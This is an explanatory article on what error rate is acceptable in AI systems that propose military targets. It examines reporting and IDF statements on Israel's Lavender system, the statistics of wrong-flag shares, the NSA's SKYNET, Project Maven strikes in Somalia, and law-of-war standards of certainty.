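# What error rate, if any, is acceptable for AI systems that pick military targets?

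## What was reported about Lavender and what the Israeli military says

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments to people, who formally make the decision. Armies use such systems to work through more intelligence than their analysts could read. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to the use of both. It limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom and what they may attack.

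In April 2024, an Israeli system called Lavender drew public attention to the question of what error rate, if any, is acceptable in software that proposes people as targets. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They told him that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10 percent of its markings were errors. The Israeli military denies that Lavender selects targets. Neither side has published the list, the ratings or the records of any test, so outsiders know how officers used Lavender only from anonymous testimony or from the military itself.

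Fortune (2024) noted in its coverage of the investigation that earlier warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The officers, however, described Lavender as a decision-support system. A person approved each strike, and the dispute is over how much that person did before approving it.

### The process the officers described

The officers said a change of policy created the demand for the system. In Israel's previous wars, they said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around him. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. The lists had a few dozen names. According to *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, an Arab News summary of the Guardian's version of the same testimony, several people used to discuss each target and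 a legal adviser signed it off. After 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target regardless of rank. A senior officer called B. said the army did not know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender filled that gap. The system drew on mass-surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on information about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to identify characteristics these men shared. It then searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

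Lavender marks a person as a suspected militant if their rating is above a threshold set by the army, and the officers said the army moved this threshold. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted for more targets. A lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Four of the six sources said the system had marked 37,000 people. According to B., that was the size of the list at its peak, and the number changed all the time depending on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. The army struck far fewer people than the system marked; B. spoke of "thousands".

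An officer then checked each target. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the officer had to confirm only that the marked person was a man. The army assumed that the armed wings of both groups had no women in their ranks, so it treated a woman on the list as a probable error. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to tell a male voice from a female one, and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A check of this kind misses every man marked by mistake. B. said that a strike still required an examination of the expected civilian harm, though other sources said that the army had decided in advance to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant.

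Officers then entered the marked people into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's house, which the officer then marked for bombing. The sources said officers targeted men at home because they were easiest to find there, since the surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a private house. One source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Officers did not always check in real time that the man was still inside, and some strikes destroyed a house when he was not there.

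The sources disagree about how long this lasted. They said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Another said the widest use came some weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The sources said the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets by April 2024. Their disagreement doesn't undermine their account of how the targeting worked, but it greatly affects any estimate of how many strikes resulted, which nobody outside the military can count.

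### Where the 10 percent comes from

Before the third week of the war, Lavender had served only as an auxiliary tool. The sources said that intelligence personnel then hand-checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found 90 percent of the markings correct. Based on that result, the army authorised officers to adopt the lists wholesale and treat a marking essentially as an order, without having to ask why the system had produced it or look at the raw intelligence. The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people in the sample whose markings were not found correct. Only Abraham's sources have described this internal check.

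The investigation is inconsistent about what the checkers counted as a correct identification. One passage refers to a person's "affiliation with Hamas", while another describes the errors as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing at all. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer on its payroll could count as correct under the first standard and as an error under the second. A source critical of the system asked whether someone who helps Hamas without being paid, or who used to belong but has left, is an operative. Another source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He expected a system trained on their communications to pick out more civilians by mistake.

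The officers said other people were mistaken for operatives too. Police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants could have similar communication patterns. Some residents shared both a name and a nickname with an operative, and some used a device that had once belonged to one. B. said most of the errors came from phones that had changed hands. A militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person in his house with his family. This differs from a wrong rating, because the phone's first owner may well have been a militant. A manual check of the list could miss the error, especially if the phone changed hands after the check. Another source said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war.

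Not all of the six objected to working this way. One intelligence source said verification was worth an officer's time for a senior commander, but with a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error", including dead civilians and attacks on the wrong person, "and to live with it". B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A third source said that, under the protocol, an officer who could not be sure of a particular marking knew that "statistically it's fine" and went ahead. The whole dispute is about whether a tested error rate for the list can replace a judgement about each person on it.

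### The Gospel and the "bottleneck"

Lavender was the second Israeli targeting system that +972 and Local Call revealed. In November 2023 they had reported on Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", which marks buildings and structures that the army says militants operate from. The system generated targets "almost automatically", according to their report as quoted by The Conversation, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The military spoke openly about the system. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it said in December 2023 that it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time and that the Gospel helped it identify combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

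The army used both systems to meet a demand for more targets. Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article fiercely critical of the war, retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the fighting, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel credits AI with supplying the additional targets. The totals are consistent with that explanation, but we cannot tell from them how much of the increase came from the software and how much from looser rules or more people assigned to the work.

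A senior Israeli intelligence officer had set out the reasoning two years before the war in *The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." The author was Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, at the time of the investigation. Sariel called human personnel a "bottleneck" because people cannot produce enough targets per day during a war, however many of them an army assigns to the task. He proposed a "target machine" that would rate people on hundreds or thousands of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own. Sariel expected the machine to produce tens of thousands of targets. He left the decision to attack with a human being, but this is in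 some tension with his view that approving targets was part of the bottleneck. The book does not mention Lavender by name.

### The military's account

When +972 asked for comment in April 2024, the military's spokesperson denied that it used AI to incriminate targets or that a kill list of the kind described existed. The spokesperson said the tools were "auxiliary" and that an analyst had to verify independently that each target was lawful. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups. It said it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was one. It also rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

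The military published a fuller explanation, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It begins with the amount of material analysts face: intercepted communications, aerial imagery, human sources and captured documents about an adversary with tens of thousands of fighters who hide among civilians. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects what the military already holds on such people. According to the IDF, staff regularly update the database and verify its data. The IDF also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives, and that a person's inclusion in it can never be the sole basis for identifying them as a target.

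The military also says that a trained analyst identifies each target under a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which allows only members of organised armed groups, people who directly participate in hostilities, and objects that contribute effectively to military action as targets. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. According to the military, other professionals then add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage and expected civilian harm of that strike. The military acknowledges that Habsora plays a more active part than Lavender because it suggests physical objects to the analyst, who must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. The military maintains that both tools reduce mistakes because analysts who use them see more of the relevant intelligence.

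The argument revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor and named after Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes one of the film's anonymous officers describing "mass killing on an industrial scale". The IDF responded the next day that only people select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Two weeks later, *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported a military official's argument that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first, without access to the rest. On 1 October the military issued a seven-point rebuttal. According to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*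 (Ben Kimon, 2026), the military said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender "assists intelligence analysts". It also said that many of the film's errors arose because interviewees knew the early intelligence work but speculated about how strikes were planned and approved.

The military has had defenders in the Israeli press. Sarit Zehavi wrote in *The truth about 'Naza,' or collateral damage* that the filmmakers had wholly misinterpreted careful efforts to prevent civilian casualties. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force operations officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions, and that in some cases the air force diverted missiles already in flight because civilians had appeared near the target. According to the newspaper, the military acknowledged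 that more mistakes can happen in complex operations, such as the rescue under fire of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, because people have less time to take in the whole battlefield, but it has made no such concession about target lists.

### Where the accounts meet and where they part

The two accounts agree that Lavender exists, that it holds intelligence on people in Gaza with suspected ties to armed groups, and that intelligence staff used it during the war. They also agree that a human being formally approved the strikes. Both sides regard members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets; A., one of the six officers and a critic of the civilian toll, called killing a Hamas soldier "clearly permitted". The two sides disagree about how the army decided that a given man was a member.

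The military's statements about what the software did are not quite consistent. In April 2024 it denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Its longer explanation, as it now stands, omits that sentence and contains only a narrower denial, that the tools select targets autonomously. +972 also obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He may not have meant Lavender, since he said the system was first used in May 2021 and the sources described Lavender as a product of the current war. He also stressed that people make the decisions. But his description is hard to reconcile with the blanket denial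 of April 2024, and on this point the officers' account is better supported.

We lack evidence of that kind for what the people did. The military answers mainly by describing its directives, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war and add that the army had approved it. A binding directive shows what the army required, but it is weak evidence of what happened in a targeting room in October 2023. Six anonymous recollections, gathered by one journalist, are also weak evidence of how most strikes came about. The military's statement to the Guardian and its longer explanation both omit how long an analyst spent on a suspected junior militant and what error rate the military's own checks found. Those two facts would do much to settle the matter.

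The objection that the witnesses saw only the first of seven stages weakens some of their claims, because officers at that stage are poorly placed to testify to how commanders weighed civilian harm. But the 10 percent figure and the 20-second check both concern identifying the person, which is part of the early intelligence work. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the military's earlier suggestion that the witnesses might never have served.

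Outside reporting has drawn attention to the Lavender testimony but has done less to corroborate it. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported the testimony in the Guardian, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender along with the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and a tool for monitoring evacuations, and judged Lavender's ratings "problematic and risky". The film *NAZA* draws on a larger group, 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *'NAZA'* that they had already published some of this testimony in earlier investigations, so the film and the Lavender article cannot count as two independent sources. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, hardly anyone in Israel, including military officials, had seen the film when the chief of staff promised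 to examine legal action against those involved. Such threats give witnesses a reason to stay anonymous, which keeps others from testing what they say. None of this later work provides a second measurement of Lavender's errors.

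## What a 10 percent error rate measures, and how it compares with human error

The 10 percent error that Abraham's sources reported is a wrong-flag share: of the people a system marks, the fraction who are not militants. Engineers often quote the false-positive rate instead, which is the fraction of all non-militants whom the system marks. Both measures count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals:

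- Wrong-flag share = non-militants marked ÷ everyone marked
- False-positive rate = non-militants marked ÷ all non-militants

The reported figures for Lavender show how much the error rate among the people a system marks can differ from its false-positive rate. If Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, it marked 3,700 non-militants. The false-positive rate also depends on the number of militants in Gaza, which is uncertain. The table uses an assumed figure of 40,000 in a population of 2.3 million.

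| | Militants | Non-militants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 33,300 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| Not marked | 6,700 | 2,256,300 | 2,263,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,260,000 | 2,300,000 |

On these numbers the false-positive rate is 3,700 ÷ 2,260,000, or about 0.16 percent. A defender of the system could accurately say that it leaves 99.8 percent of non-militants off the list, even though one in ten people on the list should not be there. The false-positive rate also depends on which population is counted. If about a quarter of Gaza's residents are adult men (another assumption), and everyone on the list is one of them, the rate among non-militant men is about 0.7 percent, roughly four times as high for the same list.

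An officer deciding whether to bomb a man on the list needs the wrong-flag share, because it estimates the chance that such a man is not a militant. A low false-positive rate cannot replace it, since the wrong-flag share also depends on how rare militants are. If *p* is the fraction of the population who are militants, *h* the fraction of militants the system marks, and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

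wrong-flag share = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]

In the table, *h* is about 83 percent. If *h* and *f* stayed the same but Gaza had only 4,000 militants, the system would mark about 3,300 militants and 3,800 other people, so more than half the list would be wrong. An army therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured in one population will hold in another, or late in a war when many of the militants are dead.

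### What the 10 percent leaves out

The sources said only that intelligence staff checked several hundred markings. If they checked 300, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy was probably between 87 and 93 percent. For a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,600 to 4,800 wrong markings. A sample of 800 would narrow the accuracy range to about 88 to 92 percent. The uncertainty is modest if the staff chose people at random from the same list that officers went on to use.

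But the army kept changing the list by moving the rating threshold. People who qualify only at a lower threshold resemble known militants less, so we should expect a higher error rate among them. As an invented example, suppose staff checked a list of 20,000 people and found 10 percent of them wrongly listed. The army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 30 percent of them wrongly listed. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19 percent, but officers might still quote 10 percent. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold should consider the 30 percent rate, because it applies to the people the decision would newly expose to attack. Nobody has published an error rate for Lavender at any other threshold. Viveros Álvarez (2024) adds in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that a stated success rate can mislead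 when a system keeps learning from new data, because the rate shifts.

More basically, the checkers needed a way to know which markings were correct. If they counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct target, their figure understates the error rate for identifying members of its military wing. Suppose they approved 270 of 300 markings, but 30 of those 270 people were police officers or civil defence workers (again, invented numbers). Under the narrower definition, only 240 markings would be correct, and the share of wrong flags would double from 10 to 20 percent.

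The training method makes the error rate harder to verify. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool Unit 8200's head of AI described in his 2023 lecture is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. That tool uses "positive unlabeled learning", which means developers train it on examples of suspected militants and on a large population in which nobody has established who is a militant. Such data contain no confirmed civilians against whom to measure false positives. Human Rights Watch also points out that Israeli authorities have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If developers trained Lavender on similarly broad definitions, anyone checking its output against the same definitions would count the resulting errors as correct identifications.

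Even a perfect check of membership would cover only one step before a strike. The army must also link the man to the right phone and establish that he is at home. Human Rights Watch says that a phone is an unreliable proxy for a person in a war zone, and that phone location data alone cannot establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Suppose, using invented rates, that the army is right about membership 90 percent of the time, about the phone's owner 95 percent of the time, and about the man's presence 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the army would be right about all three in about 77 percent of strikes (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). Out of 1,000 strikes, about 230 would hit a house without a militant target inside, although the error rate for the list was only 10 percent.

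The errors may not be independent. If they fall on the same people, a militant could be at home in as many as 90 percent of the strikes; if they never overlap, the figure is 75 percent. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, shows how errors might overlap. Software translates a man's text message, matches his phone to a name and scores his social contacts, and the analyst treats these outputs as separate pieces of evidence. If the phone registration is out of date, several of the outputs could be wrong at once.

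### SKYNET and the problem of rare targets

SKYNET, an older programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), had a much lower false-positive rate than Lavender's implied 0.16 percent, yet most of the people it flagged were probably innocent. It used phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. According to leaked slides from June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* in 2015, the analysts had data on about 55 million phones but only seven known courier phones. They looked for other phones with similar patterns of travel and use. To test the method, they removed one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and tried to find the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers.

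The analysts could get a low false-positive rate if they accepted missing half the couriers. At that setting, their main model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. After they added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 percent, or eight phones in 100,000. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that 0.18 percent of 55 million phones is about 99,000. Even 0.008 percent is 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, an invented and probably generous number, the better model would find 500 of them. Its list would have 4,900 phones, about 90 percent of them wrongly flagged.

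The test also included only seven couriers, so finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reported that the statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's assessment "ridiculously optimistic" because a model needs testing on records it has never seen. The analysts did hold each courier out of the training data in turn, but the slides do not make clear whether they also tested the model on ordinary phones it had not been trained on.

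The NSA's analysts ranked the flagged phones by how similar their users were to couriers. The top 500 included 21 phones that the agency was already monitoring, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that the method was promising. But the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His reporting took him to conflict areas, so he travelled much as a courier might.

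Nobody has shown that a strike rested on SKYNET's output alone. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* noted that outsiders do not know whether the NSA later refined the method or abandoned it. The slides are good evidence that a method with a low error rate can still flag mostly the wrong people when targets are rare, but they do not show that the NSA killed thousands of people by mistake.

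### Would people do better?

Officers working without software make mistakes too, so a 10 percent error rate might be an improvement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument, about autonomous weapons. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, list his six reasons. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information before firing. Its sensors will eventually be better than a soldier's eyes. It feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion. Unlike a soldier who expects to see an enemy, it does not ignore evidence to the contrary. It can combine more sources of information more quickly, and it can report unlawful acts by the soldiers around it. Larry Lewis, an analyst of US civilian-casualty incidents, has also argued that AI could help soldiers avoid mistaking civilians for fighters.

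Some of these reasons apply to Lavender better than others. An intelligence officer choosing names in an office is not under fire, so it matters little that a machine has no need to protect itself. The machine's lack of emotion matters more, and officer B. gave it as his reason for trusting the statistics. But by his own account, superiors still pressed for more targets even with the software in use.

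Humans have a poor record of identifying targets. According to Trabucco and Heller, human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles lost. Trabucco and Heller also cite research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep and stress degrade soldiers' judgement. In one set of experiments, people who had a gun to use were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. The Pulitzer Center (2023) published an investigation of a strike in Somalia for which a US task force had mistaken a woman and a child for an adult man.

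The Afghan figure of "nearly half" and Lavender's 10 percent have different denominators, so they don't show that the machine makes fewer errors than people. The Afghan figure is a share of civilian casualties, while Lavender's is a share of people marked. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 20 of them kill civilians, ten because of misidentification. Misidentification then accounts for half of the harmful strikes but only 1 percent of all strikes. With these invented numbers, a targeting list that is 10 percent wrong would be wrong far more often than the soldiers. The Afghan figure shows that human misidentification kills many civilians, but to calculate the share of people soldiers misidentified, we would also need to know how many they identified correctly.

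The air war against Islamic State does not provide a reliable human baseline either, because the parties disagree about how many civilians died. For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, Airwars put the minimum likely toll at 695, while the United States admitted fewer than 30 deaths. For the battle of Mosul in Iraq, the United States conceded over a third of the casualties alleged. An error rate based on the official count would therefore look much better for Deir Ezzor than for Mosul, even if the strikes were equally accurate. Across all US campaigns after September 2001, Airwars counted 91,340 declared strikes and estimated that they killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians, or roughly one civilian for every two to four strikes. Those totals include bystanders near correctly identified targets, so they too measure something different from Lavender's 10 percent.

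### US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven

The closest thing to a comparison of strikes with and without AI comes from Somalia. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme whose software detects people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and imagery. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

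Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Reports of dead or injured civilians followed about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum toll per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, a much smaller increase than the tripling of the total. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from a higher toll per strike. The proportion of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to just over one in five (a little over 30 of 153). This is weak evidence of a worsening trend, because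 a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. A former commander told The Intercept for *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) that the burden of proof had changed dramatically. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian, so the escalation began before the software could have caused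 it.

The underlying records also have limits. *Appendix A* (2023), a research dataset built from Airwars' records, contains 329 likely US strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which the US military claimed 245. An analysis on Hiiraan Online said that broad criteria help expose covert American strikes but risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. The official figures, by contrast, risk undercounting civilian deaths. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards might be one reason the US command counted dead civilians as combatants. Airwars' full record for Somalia, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while the military confirms five.

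The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven increased civilian deaths. They also give some reason to question Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, whose spokesperson called its technology critical to protecting civilians. Palantir should be able to produce evidence for that claim.

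A case from the war against Islamic State shows why even accurate detection may not be enough. During the 2019 raid on the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, the fatal error was treating the men as enemies. A test of object detection would still have counted the case as a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

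### What a fair comparison would need

Trabucco and Heller propose breaking each legal duty into the judgements it requires, such as telling a sickle from a rifle, and measuring people and machines on each. They expect machines to do better in some situations and people in others. For a system like Lavender, the natural test would give analysts and software the same past cases and the same definition of a militant, then compare their answers with evidence that neither had used. It should also include analysts working with the software, since armies use it that way. It would need to count missed militants as well as false positives, because a system can avoid false positives by marking hardly anyone.

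Tests on old cases would not show what happens in war. To find that out, armies would have to record which strikes relied on AI and investigate who died. But US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for its strikes in Somalia in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

The comparison must also include the number of strikes. If human analysts produce 50 targets and get 20 percent wrong, while software produces 5,000 and gets 10 percent wrong, the software's error rate is half as high, but it produces 500 wrong targets instead of ten. Viveros Álvarez likewise argues that when systems propose targets at unprecedented speed, even a low error rate can endanger thousands of civilians. Mark Lattimer wrote in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Civilian Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations*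 (Articles of War, 2026) that Maven had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes, with a potential rate of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a 1 percent error rate would mean ten wrong decisions an hour.

A defender of the software can answer that the other 4,500 targets in the example are real militants, and that an army without such a list might bomb less selectively. The second claim depends on what the army would otherwise have done. By the officers' account, the army turned to Lavender because people could not investigate tens of thousands of junior men one by one. If they are right, the army would not have struck the homes of most of the men on the list without Lavender.

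## How certain the law of war requires an attacker to be

No treaty sets a permitted error rate for attacks, whether a person or a machine proposes the target. The law of war regulates what attackers must know and do before they strike, so a strike that kills the wrong person may still be lawful. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States never joined it, but they must still follow those of its rules that are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

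### Distinction, doubt and verification

Under the rule of distinction, a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. This is customary law and binds both countries, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that membership makes a person a target only if his continuous function is combat. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, side with the many states and commentators who regard any member as a lawful target. Listing a man who only cooks for Hamas's military wing as a target would therefore be an error under the ICRC's definition but not under the broader one.

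Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The delegates who drafted the article debated how strong the doubt had to be and left the question open. The rule's status as customary law is also less secure. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepted the presumption for persons as customary but called the necessary level of doubt "unsettled". The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law has no separate rule on doubt. Whatever the rule's status, Israeli forces face a demanding standard from their own courts. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian it accuses of taking part in hostilities (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

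Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), planners and commanders must take every feasible step to confirm that a target is a military objective. Sari and the ICRC's study both treat this duty as customary law, so it binds Israel and the United States too. An early draft required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified targets correctly. The British delegation objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference settled on requiring feasible steps, meaning those that are practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who takes those steps complies with the duty even if the attack kills the wrong person.

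Together these rules raise two questions, whether the evidence against a person is strong enough and whether the attacker did everything feasible to test it. The evidence from a target list that is 90 percent accurate might be strong enough, but an attack based on it could still violate the rules if officers skipped a check they had time to make.

### How much doubt is too much

States that have written down a standard disagree. According to Sari, Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Under the much stricter standard in the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information. Many military lawyers reject this standard as unworkable because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

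Norway's standard, which requires more than 50 percent certainty, is the closest of these to a numerical threshold. A target list with 10 percent of its entries wrongly flagged would pass easily, but a list with 40 percent wrongly flagged would also pass. Such a minimum protects civilians only if the attacker also takes the duty to verify targets seriously.

Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of a fixed threshold. They argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty for a more valuable target, and they express the balance as a formula. An attack is lawful if:

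value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon kills him, and how closely his death is connected to the effect, such as disrupting the enemy's command. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills. The weapon is as likely to kill a misidentified civilian as a militant, so its reliability cancels out. If *r* is the value of the effect (discounted for how closely the death is connected to it) divided by the value of the harm, the attack passes when the probability of correct identification is above 1 ÷ (1 + *r*).

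If the gain from a correct strike equals the harm from a mistaken one, the attacker needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If the gain is worth ten times the harm, 10 percent is enough. If an army considers killing a civilian by mistake nine times as bad as killing a junior militant is useful, it needs to be more than 90 percent sure, and a target list that is 10 percent wrong falls just short. Schmitt and Schauss offer the formula as an aid to thinking, not for calculations like these. They warn that nobody can measure the value of an effect, and they decline to say where the threshold lies.

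The legal scholar Adil Haque agrees that the required certainty varies, but he argues in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* for a minimum. However valuable the target is, he says, attackers must reasonably believe that it is military, based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". He would therefore forbid an attack at 10 percent certainty, which the formula could allow. Above the minimum, the certainty he requires rises steeply as the target's value falls, because he considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. They are right that states have not adopted Haque's full scheme, but the Norwegian, French and Spanish standards all suggest that some minimum exists.

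Haque illustrates his view with an American-led coalition strike on the Razzo family's homes in Mosul in September 2015, which killed four people. Analysts had watched the homes for 95 minutes over three days. They saw unarmed men open a gate for vehicles and took this as "access control" at an Islamic State site, although men also open gates at family homes. Haque argues that evidence does not help an attacker verify a target if it fits a civilian as well as a fighter.

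Both scholarly approaches require more certainty about a junior militant than about a commander, so the disagreement between them matters less for Lavender than it might seem. The officers who spoke to +972 described the opposite practice, in which the army verified commanders carefully and accepted a margin of error for junior men. An army short of analysts has an understandable reason to assign them to its most important targets. The shortage may affect which checks are feasible, but it does not strengthen weak evidence about a junior man.

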